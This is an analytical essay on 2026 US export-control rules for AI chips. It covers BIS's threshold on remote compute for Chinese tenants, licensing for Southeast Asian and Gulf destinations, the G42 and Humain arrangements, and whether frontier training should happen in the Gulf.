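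WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much as a small order. But the two figures measure different things. The Diffusion Rule counted chips shipped to one recipient in a year, so a buyer could have built up a large stock over several years. The new threshold limits what an operator's Chinese customers can use at one time.

The limit does not depend on how long a tenant uses the chips. A tenant that uses 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds it, but one that uses 750 all year does not, even though it gets about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, two-fifths of the compute used to train GPT-4.

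The BIS rule also does not make clear whether an operator must add together the use of separate restricted customers, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) observes. Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each in one building could count as ten small tenants or as one block of nearly 16 million TPP. A cautious operator will assume they count as one block, which is how WilmerHale describes the count.

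Splitting a large tenancy between buildings does not avoid the limit if the buildings work together. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which it defines as sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unit. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping capacity for Chinese customers separate from the rest. As the law firms describe it, the definition leaves a gap. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and run separate jobs on them without any single data centre or linked group passing the limit. It could not easily combine them into one large run, because connecting the sites for that purpose would probably make them linked. The rule is therefore better suited to stopping one big training run than many smaller ones.

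### Customers behind customers

Chinese developers could get around a limit on Chinese tenants by working through a non-Chinese tenant. Section 744.24 covers indirect access, and BIS interprets "for" broadly here. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a sender needs a licence if it knows that the data centre serves a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one.

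The last of these is the broadest. The rule is meant to prevent companies from training models to order for Chinese clients on rented chips. But the same wording also appears to cover a Singaporean company that serves its own model to customers around the region, some of them Chinese, which seems quite different. It is unclear how an operator should calculate the share of computing power that goes to such customers.

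The new rule requires the operator or its supplier to find all this out. A supplier must learn enough about the data centre's know-your-customer checks to tell whether persons based in China or another D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the checks.

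Cloud companies do not usually tell hardware suppliers who their customers are, and their contracts with those customers may forbid it. Under a presumption of knowledge, a Malaysian operator that keeps its customer list private will have trouble buying chips, even if every customer on it is Malaysian. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to have to amend existing contracts. Holland & Knight reads the duty as covering control as well as ownership, which makes it harder to satisfy with a chart of shareholdings. A company can direct a start-up through loans or a contract without owning any shares in it.

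BIS does not always have to establish what a company knew. It can also notify a company individually that certain items need a licence for a given customer or destination, after which the company cannot claim ignorance.

### Operators that already hold the chips

Most of the chips that Chinese developers rented before November 2026 were already in place, so a rule about new shipments would have left them alone for years. BIS reaches them by treating a change of use as a transfer. If an operator imports servers lawfully for Malaysian banks and later gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, that counts as a transfer within Malaysia and needs a licence. The duty rests on whoever holds the equipment, even if that company took no part in the original import. Two further provisions support this:

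- A supplier that ships without a licence must in specified circumstances warn the recipient that a later switch to the restricted use needs BIS's permission, as Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains.
- Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not take them outside the rule. The EAR normally release a foreign product that contains only a small proportion of American parts, and BIS has switched off that allowance for anyone who knows of the restricted use.

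Section 744.24 does not exempt American operators. Oracle, which reportedly leases compute to Tencent, is subject to the same rule as a Malaysian company of any size.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that operators of services already running must hold the licence by 17 February 2027, and that a pending application is not enough. BIS does not define the "significant" computing power that brings an operator under this deadline. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) takes it to mean the same 12 million TPP, and WilmerHale thinks BIS probably meant this, but an operator with 10 million TPP of Chinese business cannot be certain that the deadline doesn't apply to it.

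BIS writes that a data centre that misses the date will "face future export restrictions", but WilmerHale notes that the agency does not say which prohibition the licence would give relief from. An operator that carried on past the date might not be breaking any stated rule, but it would risk its next order of chips, which may be the worse penalty for a growing company.

### The exception for recommendations

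Operators may provide Chinese companies with any amount of computing power for a "commercial recommender system" without a licence, provided that someone reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank or suggest products or content to users based on their behaviour and purchases. BIS exempts them because it considers that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exception for recommendation systems matters most to companies such as ByteDance, whose short-video business runs on recommendations, and Alibaba, whose core business is online retail. But BIS limited it to systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking and suggesting, and the exception excludes anything that generates new content. The same chips can also train language models, so a ByteDance cluster would have to run only recommendations to qualify. An operator that rents out whole machines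 ordinarily cannot see the code running on them, which makes exclusive use hard to verify.

### Five countries and the position of the Emirates

The rule's second main part regulates chips by destination, regardless of who uses them. Since 19 November 2026 anyone sending advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil has needed a licence, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS decides case by case and, according to Greenberg Traurig, considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. In the preamble, BIS also raises the possibility of penalties for states that tolerate evasion.

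Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt as recipients, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with details of the products. This gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage. Microsoft can add a data hall in Johor without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait, even if neither has any Chinese customers. The risk of diversion is a reasonable ground for treating an established American company differently from a two-year-old firm held through the Cayman Islands, but a less convincing one for treating it differently from a national telecoms company.

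The two licences are independent, as some of the reported rentals show. The multiples below assume Blackwell chips at 36,000 TPP and, for Oracle, chips at least as powerful as the H100.

| Reported rental | Computing power against the threshold | Licence for use by the Chinese tenant | Licence based on destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance from Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | 108 times | Yes | Yes |
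| INF Tech from Indosat, Indonesia | 7 times | Yes | Yes, for any new shipment |
| Moonshot, Europe (under discussion) | 24 times or more | Yes | Not under the five-country rule |
| Tencent from Oracle, Southeast Asia | 130 times or more | Yes | Exempt if Oracle is the recipient and its supplier reports |

Moonshot wanted its European clusters to serve users, but § 744.24 does not distinguish between training a model and running one.

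Law firms disagree about whether the rule adds a licence requirement for a sixth country, the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight lists one, with an exception for approved companies. WilmerHale, Steptoe, Morrison Foerster and Greenberg Traurig list only the other five countries, as does BIS in its own summary of the rule.

The July 2026 rule on the Emirates suggests how both accounts can be right. BIS took the country out of the group whose members need a licence, but meant to keep the requirement for everyone not on its approved list. It wrote this into the regulations for weaker AI chips. For the most powerful ones it left the text unchanged, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) shows, and announced that it would keep enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement there. BIS deleted that requirement in November. If it had put nothing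 in its place, any company in Abu Dhabi could have bought Blackwells without a licence while still needing one for weaker chips, which BIS can hardly have intended.

Holland & Knight's version therefore probably describes a new provision that preserves an old policy. This is an inference from the July rule, and only the amended wording of § 742.6 can confirm it. Either way, a company in the Emirates still needs a licence unless it is on the approved list. Recipients on the list remain subject to § 744.24, because the July Federal Register text leaves end-use controls in force for them. An approved company in Abu Dhabi would need permission to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese developer.

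The third part of the rule covers chips that foundries outside China might make for Chinese companies. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, and BIS now allows fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country subject to a licence requirement. Holland & Knight says the rule also affects Israeli chip designers, who cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

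### Whether BIS has the power to do this

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Computing time is not an item, as BIS advised in 2009 and 2014. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 Act supports every part of the new rule, and adds that Congress described the Remote Access Security Act as an expansion of the agency's authority.

The best argument for BIS's authority is that it would be regulating hardware, as it always has, based on what the hardware is for. The EAR have long required licences for ordinary goods that the exporter knows will go into certain missile programmes, and this is not regarded as licensing missile-building. BIS can likewise refuse to let a server go to a data centre that will use it for a Chinese developer. The 2009 opinion does not prevent this, because it concerned only whether a cloud company exports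 anything to its customer, not what conditions BIS may attach to the servers the company buys.

For new shipments I think this reply succeeds.

Washington's case is weaker for chips already in place. The EAR define a transfer to include a change of end use, which helps BIS, but an operator that replaces a Malaysian customer with a Chinese one might say that the use, renting out computing power, has stayed the same. BIS has to argue that the customer's identity is part of the use. That position is defensible, because the whole EAR section defines the prohibited use by who benefits from it.

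The 90-day requirement has the least legal support. An operator that signed a Chinese tenant in 2025 and has changed nothing since has made no export, reexport or transfer under any definition. Requiring a licence from that operator comes close to regulating the service itself, which BIS said it did not do. This may be why the agency threatens such operators with future restrictions instead of alleging a violation. It can refuse licences for the next shipment whether or not it has authority over the current service, so an operator could win the legal argument and still get no more chips.

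A direct challenge in court would be difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual procedures for reviewing agency action, and companies that depend on BIS for licences seldom want to sue it. The question is more likely to reach a court if BIS fines an operator and the operator refuses to pay. If Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act first, the Act would remove most of the legal doubt about later conduct.

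### Whether majority use needed a licence all along

BIS also maintains in the preamble that the 2023 licence requirement for chips sent "for an entity" based in China "is not, and has never been" limited to deliveries. In its view, the requirement has always covered a Chinese company's indirect purchases and its majority use of a data centre. It adds that companies that broke the requirement should report themselves.

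The National Law Review mocks BIS's reading of the 2023 requirement as a discovery that computing services for China were always illegal. BIS's claim is narrower, because its reading leaves out minority tenants, for whom § 744.24 is new. A tenant can now need a licence under either test. One that takes 300 of the 400 H100s in a small data centre is far below the 12 million TPP threshold in § 744.24 but has a majority, so the 2023 requirement applies. One that takes 2,000 of the 100,000 H100s on a large campus has only 2% of the site but more than twice the threshold, so § 744.24 applies.

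BIS has a good case on the purchases. "For" has to mean something beyond "to", and if an operator orders a cluster because a Chinese company has signed a contract for it, the cluster is, in ordinary English, bought for that company.

The case on majority use is weaker. The words "for an entity" contain no percentage, and the 50% figure comes from the 2026 preamble. BIS had not withdrawn its opinions of 2009 and 2014. In its guidance of 31 May 2026, which dealt specifically with Chinese firms outside China, it did not ask data centres to stop anything. In July 2026, when BIS set out which licence requirements for advanced chips it was enforcing, it described shipments "to entities" with Chinese headquarters or parents and did not mention remote users. That passage concerned a different section of the EAR, so it doesn't refute the agency's position, but a careful operator reading it that summer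 would have found no warning. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable", which seems about right.

Lawyers consulted at the time thought INF Tech's rental in Jakarta was lawful. On BIS's reading, the sale of the 32 racks to Indosat needed a licence if INF was to use more than half of the data centre's computing power. Whether it did depends on whether its use is measured against the new racks alone or the whole site. INF had contracted for the new racks, but if Indosat's site held many other advanced chips, INF's share of the total could have been under half. Steptoe asks whether renting whole machines to Chinese users remains viable at all, since such a tenant is the only user of each machine it rents.

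Nvidia reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, which is nearly the inverse of the BIS line. This may be a coincidence, or the majority reading may have been circulating in the industry before November.

An operator or supplier that accepts the invitation to self-report earns credit with BIS but concedes an interpretation it might have defeated, while a company that stays silent relies on winning that argument later. Companies would contest any penalty for a 2024 shipment by arguing that BIS had given no fair notice of what "for" meant. They cannot make that argument for shipments after 19 November 2026, because BIS has now published its interpretation.

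## Whether American developers should build in the Gulf

In July 2026, four months before it restricted Chinese developers' rentals in Southeast Asia, BIS let eight American companies bring advanced chips into the United Arab Emirates (UAE) without a licence. Supporters of building there want the Gulf's electricity and money, and want its governments to rely on American rather than Chinese technology. Opponents want most frontier training (training the most capable current models) to stay in the United States, because a host state can gain access to the chips and models on its territory.

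### The agreements from 2024 to early 2026

The Emirati party to most of these agreements is G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres and sells AI and cloud services. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a board seat. By then G42 had removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and moved work onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. An assurance agreement with the US and UAE governments, which Microsoft described as binding and the first of its kind, gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used Microsoft's technology. Government export-control officers usually check foreign recipients, but here an investor with a financial interest in the recipient's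 success took on that job.

The American and Emirati governments announced a broader framework on 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a five-gigawatt campus on ten square miles, which G42 would build and several American companies would help to operate. The campus's computing power is reserved for American "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, and the two governments agreed to strengthen know-your-customer checks. A White House fact sheet added that the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

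A preliminary deal that month provided for 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Democratic minority on the US Senate's banking committee. In November 2025, G42 received permission for far fewer, up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a version of Blackwell. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, got permission for the same number. Each approval was almost exactly the size of the cluster ByteDance was planning in Malaysia.

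The first large project on the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster. According to G42 (2025), the company is building it for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank as partners. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it and Oracle would operate the site, so G42 is roughly the landlord and OpenAI the main tenant. It is unclear from the announcements who will own the chips.

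Only the first 200 megawatts of the campus were close to use in late October 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described them as almost finished, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave 2026 as their start year. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had said in January that the first chip deliveries would bring this phase online. But at 120 kilowatts a rack, 35,000 chips draw some 58 megawatts before cooling, less than a third of that capacity. Even if the 35,000 were modules with two chips each, which Nvidia also sells under the name GB300, they would not use the full 200 megawatts. The remaining chips had to come under other permissions, which the July rule provided.

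In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that G42 had also agreed to build a monitoring system called a "common operating picture". The system was meant to let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of US export rules.

### The July 2026 rule

The rule, which took effect on 10 July 2026, removed the UAE from two lists of countries that raise proliferation concerns, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons and D:4 for missiles, and added it to Country Group A:5. The UAE is the only A:5 country outside the multilateral export-control regimes, through which supplier states coordinate their controls, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story. BIS cited the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began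 in February, and the export-control officer BIS keeps in the country.

AI chips still need a licence unless the recipient is on the approved list in Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the EAR. The table shows the position under the rule as published in the Federal Register, with Saudi Arabia's Humain for comparison.

| Recipient | Permission for advanced chips | End date |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | None |
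| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence needed | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably | Set by each licence |
| Other companies in the UAE | Licence needed, or a successful request to join the list | Set by each licence |
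| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Licence for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips | Set by the licence |

The government's entry does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors, which still have to apply for licences. G42 and Core42 may receive AI chips, but not the military and other sensitive goods that the American companies and government agencies can now get under a licence exception. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is not on the list.

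### What "become U.S. companies" might mean

G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, to "become U.S. companies" or apply to keep their status. (Skadden gives 10 April, but the published rule gives 6 April both times it states the deadline.) EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such a condition and did not know how G42 could meet it.

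The condition appears only in the preamble, where BIS explains its reasons. The binding part, which amends the regulations, has a note that the two companies' authorisation "shall automatically expire" on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS", and the note does not mention becoming American. Under the literal wording, G42 could become a US company in March 2027 and still lose its authorisation if BIS gave no notice. BIS could also extend the authorisation if G42 had changed nothing. The preamble therefore indicates what BIS wants, but the decision remains at its discretion.

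June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law, told EnterpriseAM that the rule leaves open whether G42 would need an American headquarters, an American parent or different shareholders. The EAR usually looks at where the ultimate parent is headquartered, so G42 would remain Emirati if it registered in Delaware but its ultimate parent stayed in Abu Dhabi. G42 would have a stronger case as a subsidiary of one of the eight American companies listed in the supplement, which also covers their subsidiaries. But BIS wrote "U.S.-headquartered" for the eight and "U.S. companies" for G42, and nobody outside the agency knows whether it meant to set a different test.

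G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and relayed by The Next Web. Another option in the report is setting up a new US company. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares in G42, so BIS evidently did not consider minority American ownership enough. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring.

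A sale to American owners could damage G42's business. The company offers "sovereign AI", in which governments in the Middle East and Africa use its computing power and keep legal control over their data and systems. But American courts can order American companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" G42's pitch.

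Experts have offered several explanations for the deadline. It may be a checkpoint that lets Washington withdraw if chips or computing power reach China. Washington may intend to trade it for progress on the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has pledged to invest in the United States. Or the administration may want a stake for itself, like the one it took in the chipmaker Intel. These explanations are compatible, and the loose wording is consistent with all of them.

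G42 can apply through BIS's advisory-opinion process. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, so if G42 applies in early March 2027, it should have an answer before the deadline. The effect of a lapse on OpenAI would depend on who receives the chips. If Oracle or OpenAI's subsidiary receives the servers and G42 supplies only the building, the deadline may matter little to Stargate UAE. If G42 receives them, the next shipment after 6 April would need a licence.

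### Saudi Arabia's licence and Humain's tenants

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns 51% of Humain and the state oil company Aramco owns 49%, since a deal that closed on 1 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. Humain aims to have three gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. The 35,000 chips it is allowed to import would use about 2% of that, excluding cooling, so nearly all of the plan depends on licences that the US government has yet to grant.

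Park contrasts the UAE's standing status with a Saudi licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user and that "may be ephemeral". She attributes the difference partly to the UAE's closer defence ties and partly to compliance. BIS has an officer in the UAE who works with local authorities, and it is not clear that Humain has a comparable arrangement. The UAE also signed its framework six months earlier. She doesn't think links to China explain the difference, because members of Congress have raised concerns about both countries.

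The contrast is clear for the American companies, which face no quantity limit or expiry date in the UAE. It is less clear for G42, which can buy any number of chips until April. BIS licences normally run for four years, and if Humain's did too, it would outlast G42's current authorisation by more than two years.

Few of Humain's tenants have firm contracts. In October 2026 the AI cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary framework with Humain and DataVolt, a data-centre developer, for up to 50 megawatts, half of the first phase of a planned site in Neom, on the Red Sea. Elon Musk's xAI announced plans in November 2025 for a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain. Humain also has an agreement with Nvidia for up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips, according to the Ukrainian outlet UA.News' *从石油到人工智能* (2026) (roughly, "From oil to AI"). These figures may overlap,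 because one company's building can hold another's chips for a third company's use, so adding them could overstate Humain's size.

### Electricity, money and the choice of supplier

Supporters of building in the Gulf argue first from a shortage of electricity. Rod Solaimani, who handles OpenAI's policy work in the region, told the UAE's state news agency that the company's discussions with Emirati officials began in 2023 and concerned whether the world would have enough chips and energy (WAM, *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress*, 2026). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, has stressed the value of trusted partners that can supply gigawatts of power and run American technology, according to a G42 press release carried by AAP (*U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners*). Some data-centre projects in the United States have run into delays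 and local opposition.

The Gulf's advantage is more its ability to build power stations than any surplus of electricity it has now. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does today, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The country's only nuclear plant, the four-reactor Barakah, generates about that much, so the campus would need roughly another plant of that size. The UAE government owns the utilities and has the money, so it can probably add plants and power lines faster than most American utilities can. But cooling servers in desert heat raises the cost of each calculation.

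The second attraction is capital. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. However, a developer can take Gulf money without building in the Gulf, as Anthropic has done. In a staff memo that Wired published in July 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because authoritarian governments could use them for military advantage or as leverage over democracies. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 lists no Gulf investor among the holders of 5% or more. The capital argument is stronger for a campus that the host pays for, since the host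 would be unlikely to finance it elsewhere.

Supporters also argue that a Gulf state denied American chips will turn to China. Their best evidence is that Washington got G42 to remove Huawei equipment in return for access to American chips. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute sees a "genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and American cloud companies and describes the region as part of an American computing network that can serve places far from the United States.

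China is a weak competitor in AI chips, at least for now. Its factories cannot meet demand at home, and EnterpriseAM notes that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell for training and that chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. The UAE therefore has nowhere else to buy a frontier training cluster, so Washington could set stricter terms without losing it as a customer. China competes better in cloud services, which need less advanced hardware. Huawei's cloud has operated in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, so American access has not pushed Chinese suppliers out of the region.

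### What a host state could do with the chips and weights

Opponents of building in the Gulf worry most that a host government could copy a model's weights. The weights fit on a few small drives, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Developers encrypt weights in storage, and Nvidia's recent chips can keep them encrypted while in use. But researchers with physical access have broken comparable protections on server processors. A host government can get that access because it controls who enters buildings on its territory and can compel local staff to cooperate.

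The concern is greater in Abu Dhabi because G42's chairman is also the national security adviser. If Emirati intelligence wanted a model, the same person would be responsible for making the request and for refusing it. The monitoring that G42 agreed to does not address this risk, because it is designed to show who logs in to the clusters, and a host could copy weights from inside the building without logging in as a customer.

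Supporters can reply that the UAE would risk far more than it could gain by stealing a model. The country depends on the United States for replacement chips, software updates and much of its defence, and it would put all of them at risk for a model that would be surpassed within months. This is a persuasive argument against theft as deliberate policy by the present government, but it does less to rule out theft by a disloyal employee, whether acting alone or recruited by a third country.

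China is the third country that has most concerned American officials. Senate Banking Democrats say that, under the Biden administration, American intelligence reportedly concluded that China had improved its missiles with technology from G42, and officials considered adding G42 to the Entity List over its dealings with Chinese companies. They also say that G42 committed to sell its Chinese investments but reportedly moved them to another Abu Dhabi investment firm. Helberg told Congress in February that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its ties to China. The two accounts concern different periods and can both be true. The monitoring system is the best check on future dealings, but its value depends on whether American officials can see the raw records or only what G42 chooses to show them. Neither side has published that detail.

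The host also gains leverage without stealing anything. In early November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, government services, investment and the use of its models. A company that sells to a government, seeks its money and places a large cluster on its land will find it hard to refuse that government a favour. Microsoft and Silver Lake, as investors in G42, also have reason to lobby Washington to let chip shipments continue. The lock-in that Soliman welcomes would make it harder for Washington to carry out a threat to stop them.

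### Keeping most training at home

The Biden administration wrote its preference for home training into the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for the most advanced training in the United States and close allies, so that the industry did not move offshore as battery manufacturing had. Under the rule, a large American cloud company could earn a status that let it install chips in most countries without a licence for each shipment. In exchange it had to accept limits on where it put them:

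- At least 50% of its AI computing power had to be in the United States.
- At least 75% had to be in the United States and the group of close allies taken together.
- No more than 7% could be in any one country outside that group, which is where the UAE and Saudi Arabia fell.

A company with one gigawatt of chips in Abu Dhabi would have needed more than 14 gigawatts of such chips worldwide to keep its share there within the 7% limit. To fill the five-gigawatt campus, American companies together would have needed about 71 gigawatts worldwide. Emirati companies faced a separate national cap, which for an ordinary country was 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. G42's 35,000 Blackwells come to 1.26 billion TPP, which would have exceeded the cap by more than half unless G42 had won its own special approval.

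The percentages would have stopped any single host from holding a large share of American computing power, which limits the damage if that host seizes the chips or threatens to. They would have done less to keep training in the United States, because they applied to an operator's chips regardless of what its customers did with them. Oracle could have put 7% of its capacity in Abu Dhabi and rented all of it to OpenAI, which could have trained its best model there without Oracle exceeding the limit. A separate part of the rule, the export classification for model weights, dealt with theft.

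When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The UAE later accepted American monitoring in exchange for access, which gives some support to the diplomatic point. But the administration did not replace the rule's location limits. BIS writes that the July 2026 rule gives the UAE access "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but the rule sets no ratio or ceiling to ensure this. Since BIS deleted the Diffusion Rule's remaining provisions in November, export law has not limited how much of its training an American developer may do in the UAE.

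The UAE's commitment to match its own data centres with American ones, described in a 2025 White House fact sheet, might partly serve the same purpose. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 in Minneapolis. These 80 megawatts are well short of Stargate UAE's first 200, though Emirati funds also finance American data centres that other companies build. The commitment sets a one-to-one ratio, whereas a company at the Diffusion Rule's limits would have had at least seven times as much capacity in the United States as in the UAE.

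Supporters of building can fairly answer that setting a percentage does not supply power. If American grids cannot connect new clusters fast enough, a ban on training in the Gulf would delay models without moving any training to the United States. How much the Gulf can relieve the power shortage depends on how soon its capacity is ready. The UAE announced its campus in May 2025 and had about 200 megawatts nearly ready 17 months later. That would be a respectable pace in Texas, but it is not fast enough to free developers from the shortage.

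### Conflicts of interest

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an entity associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. At least $187 million of that reportedly went to Trump family entities, and at least $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's choice as Middle East envoy, according to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. G42's chief executive and general counsel later joined World Liberty's board. In May 2025, the month of the campus announcement, World Liberty said that MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also controls, would use its digital dollar to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The senators' staff count ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE and see a possible "pay to play" scheme.

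Helberg rejected the suggestion at the February hearing, saying it assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, when the United States wants to export AI chips. His reply covers the general policy but not the particular terms, which were better for the UAE than for its neighbours. The Next Web notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. The sequence also has innocent explanations. American companies and officials had been drawing G42 away from China since at least the Microsoft deal of 2024, under a different president. Humain received the same number of chips in November 2025 without a comparable stake in World Liberty, although the Trump family has other business in Saudi Arabia.

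The conflict of interest reduces how much anyone should infer from the approvals, but it cannot settle whether the data centres are a good idea, since officials can adopt a sound policy for bad reasons. Without the payments, the decision to exempt G42 from licensing would be fair evidence that American security agencies had examined the company and were satisfied. Given the payments, an outsider needs to see the agencies' assessment, which the administration has not published. Democratic lawmakers said before the November 2026 midterm elections that they would investigate if they won control of Congress. Soliman doubted that a change of control would reverse American cooperation with the Gulf.

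### Training or inference

No developer is confirmed to have trained a frontier model in the Gulf. Developers seldom disclose where they train, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that none has, but the construction schedule also suggests this. Stargate UAE's first phase was still unfinished in late October 2026, and OpenAI cannot have trained a model there before it had working halls. The first shipments had arrived by July, when Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* linked to the Emirati ambassador's announcement of them. Even the Gulf's own G42, working with partners, trained Jais, an Arabic language model released in 2023, on a supercomputer in Santa Clara, California.

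The two governments presented the campus mainly as a place for inference. The U.S. Department of Commerce emphasised quick responses for the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, an advantage that does not matter for training. Xiao has likewise presented AI services as an Emirati export.

The hardware would allow either use. After cooling, 200 megawatts can power roughly 100,000 Blackwell chips. Running at 35% of peak speed for 90 days, the same assumptions as for the Remote Access Rule's threshold, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, 30 times the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025, took around 5 × 10²⁶. OpenAI could therefore train a model of that size in Abu Dhabi within months of the first phase opening, if it used the whole site. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely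 that only part of the training would happen there, because the developer can run the model's many practice attempts on Gulf chips and adjust the weights in the United States.

An inference-only policy would also do little to prevent the theft of model weights. A site that serves users must hold the finished model's weights for as long as the developer offers the model there, while a training site holds only unfinished versions until the end of a run. A developer worried about theft should therefore be at least as careful about serving its best model from Abu Dhabi as about training there. The better reason to train at home is that an interruption does more damage to training than to inference. If a host closes an inference site, the developer can send users' requests to another one, with some delay and perhaps a shortage of capacity, but a developer that loses a training site in the middle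 of a large run needs another cluster of the same size, and few exist.

After Iran named the campus as a target, the UAE decided to replace the single site with a network of smaller, hardened ones, according to a Reuters report summarised in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Smaller sites can serve users well enough, but combining them for one very large training run would be harder.

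## What host governments want and how they have responded

Governments that host offshore compute want the investment, and most want to keep both American and Chinese customers. They defend the business by arguing that a data centre is a lawful investment, that a host may serve both powers, and that its own law governs what happens on its territory.

The day after BIS released the Remote Access Rule, Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said that the chip trade raised the nation's productivity and complied with international law, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026). She also said that Indonesia was a friend of the United States and had consistently been nonaligned. Thailand's Board of Investment, which grants incentives to investors, had said in May 2026 that the country must "maintain neutrality" between Washington and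 Beijing, as The Nation's *Thailand Crackdown* reports. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade, told parliament that the country had no legal obligation to enforce other states' unilateral export controls, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*. Singapore does enforce multilateral controls, including those of the UN Security Council.

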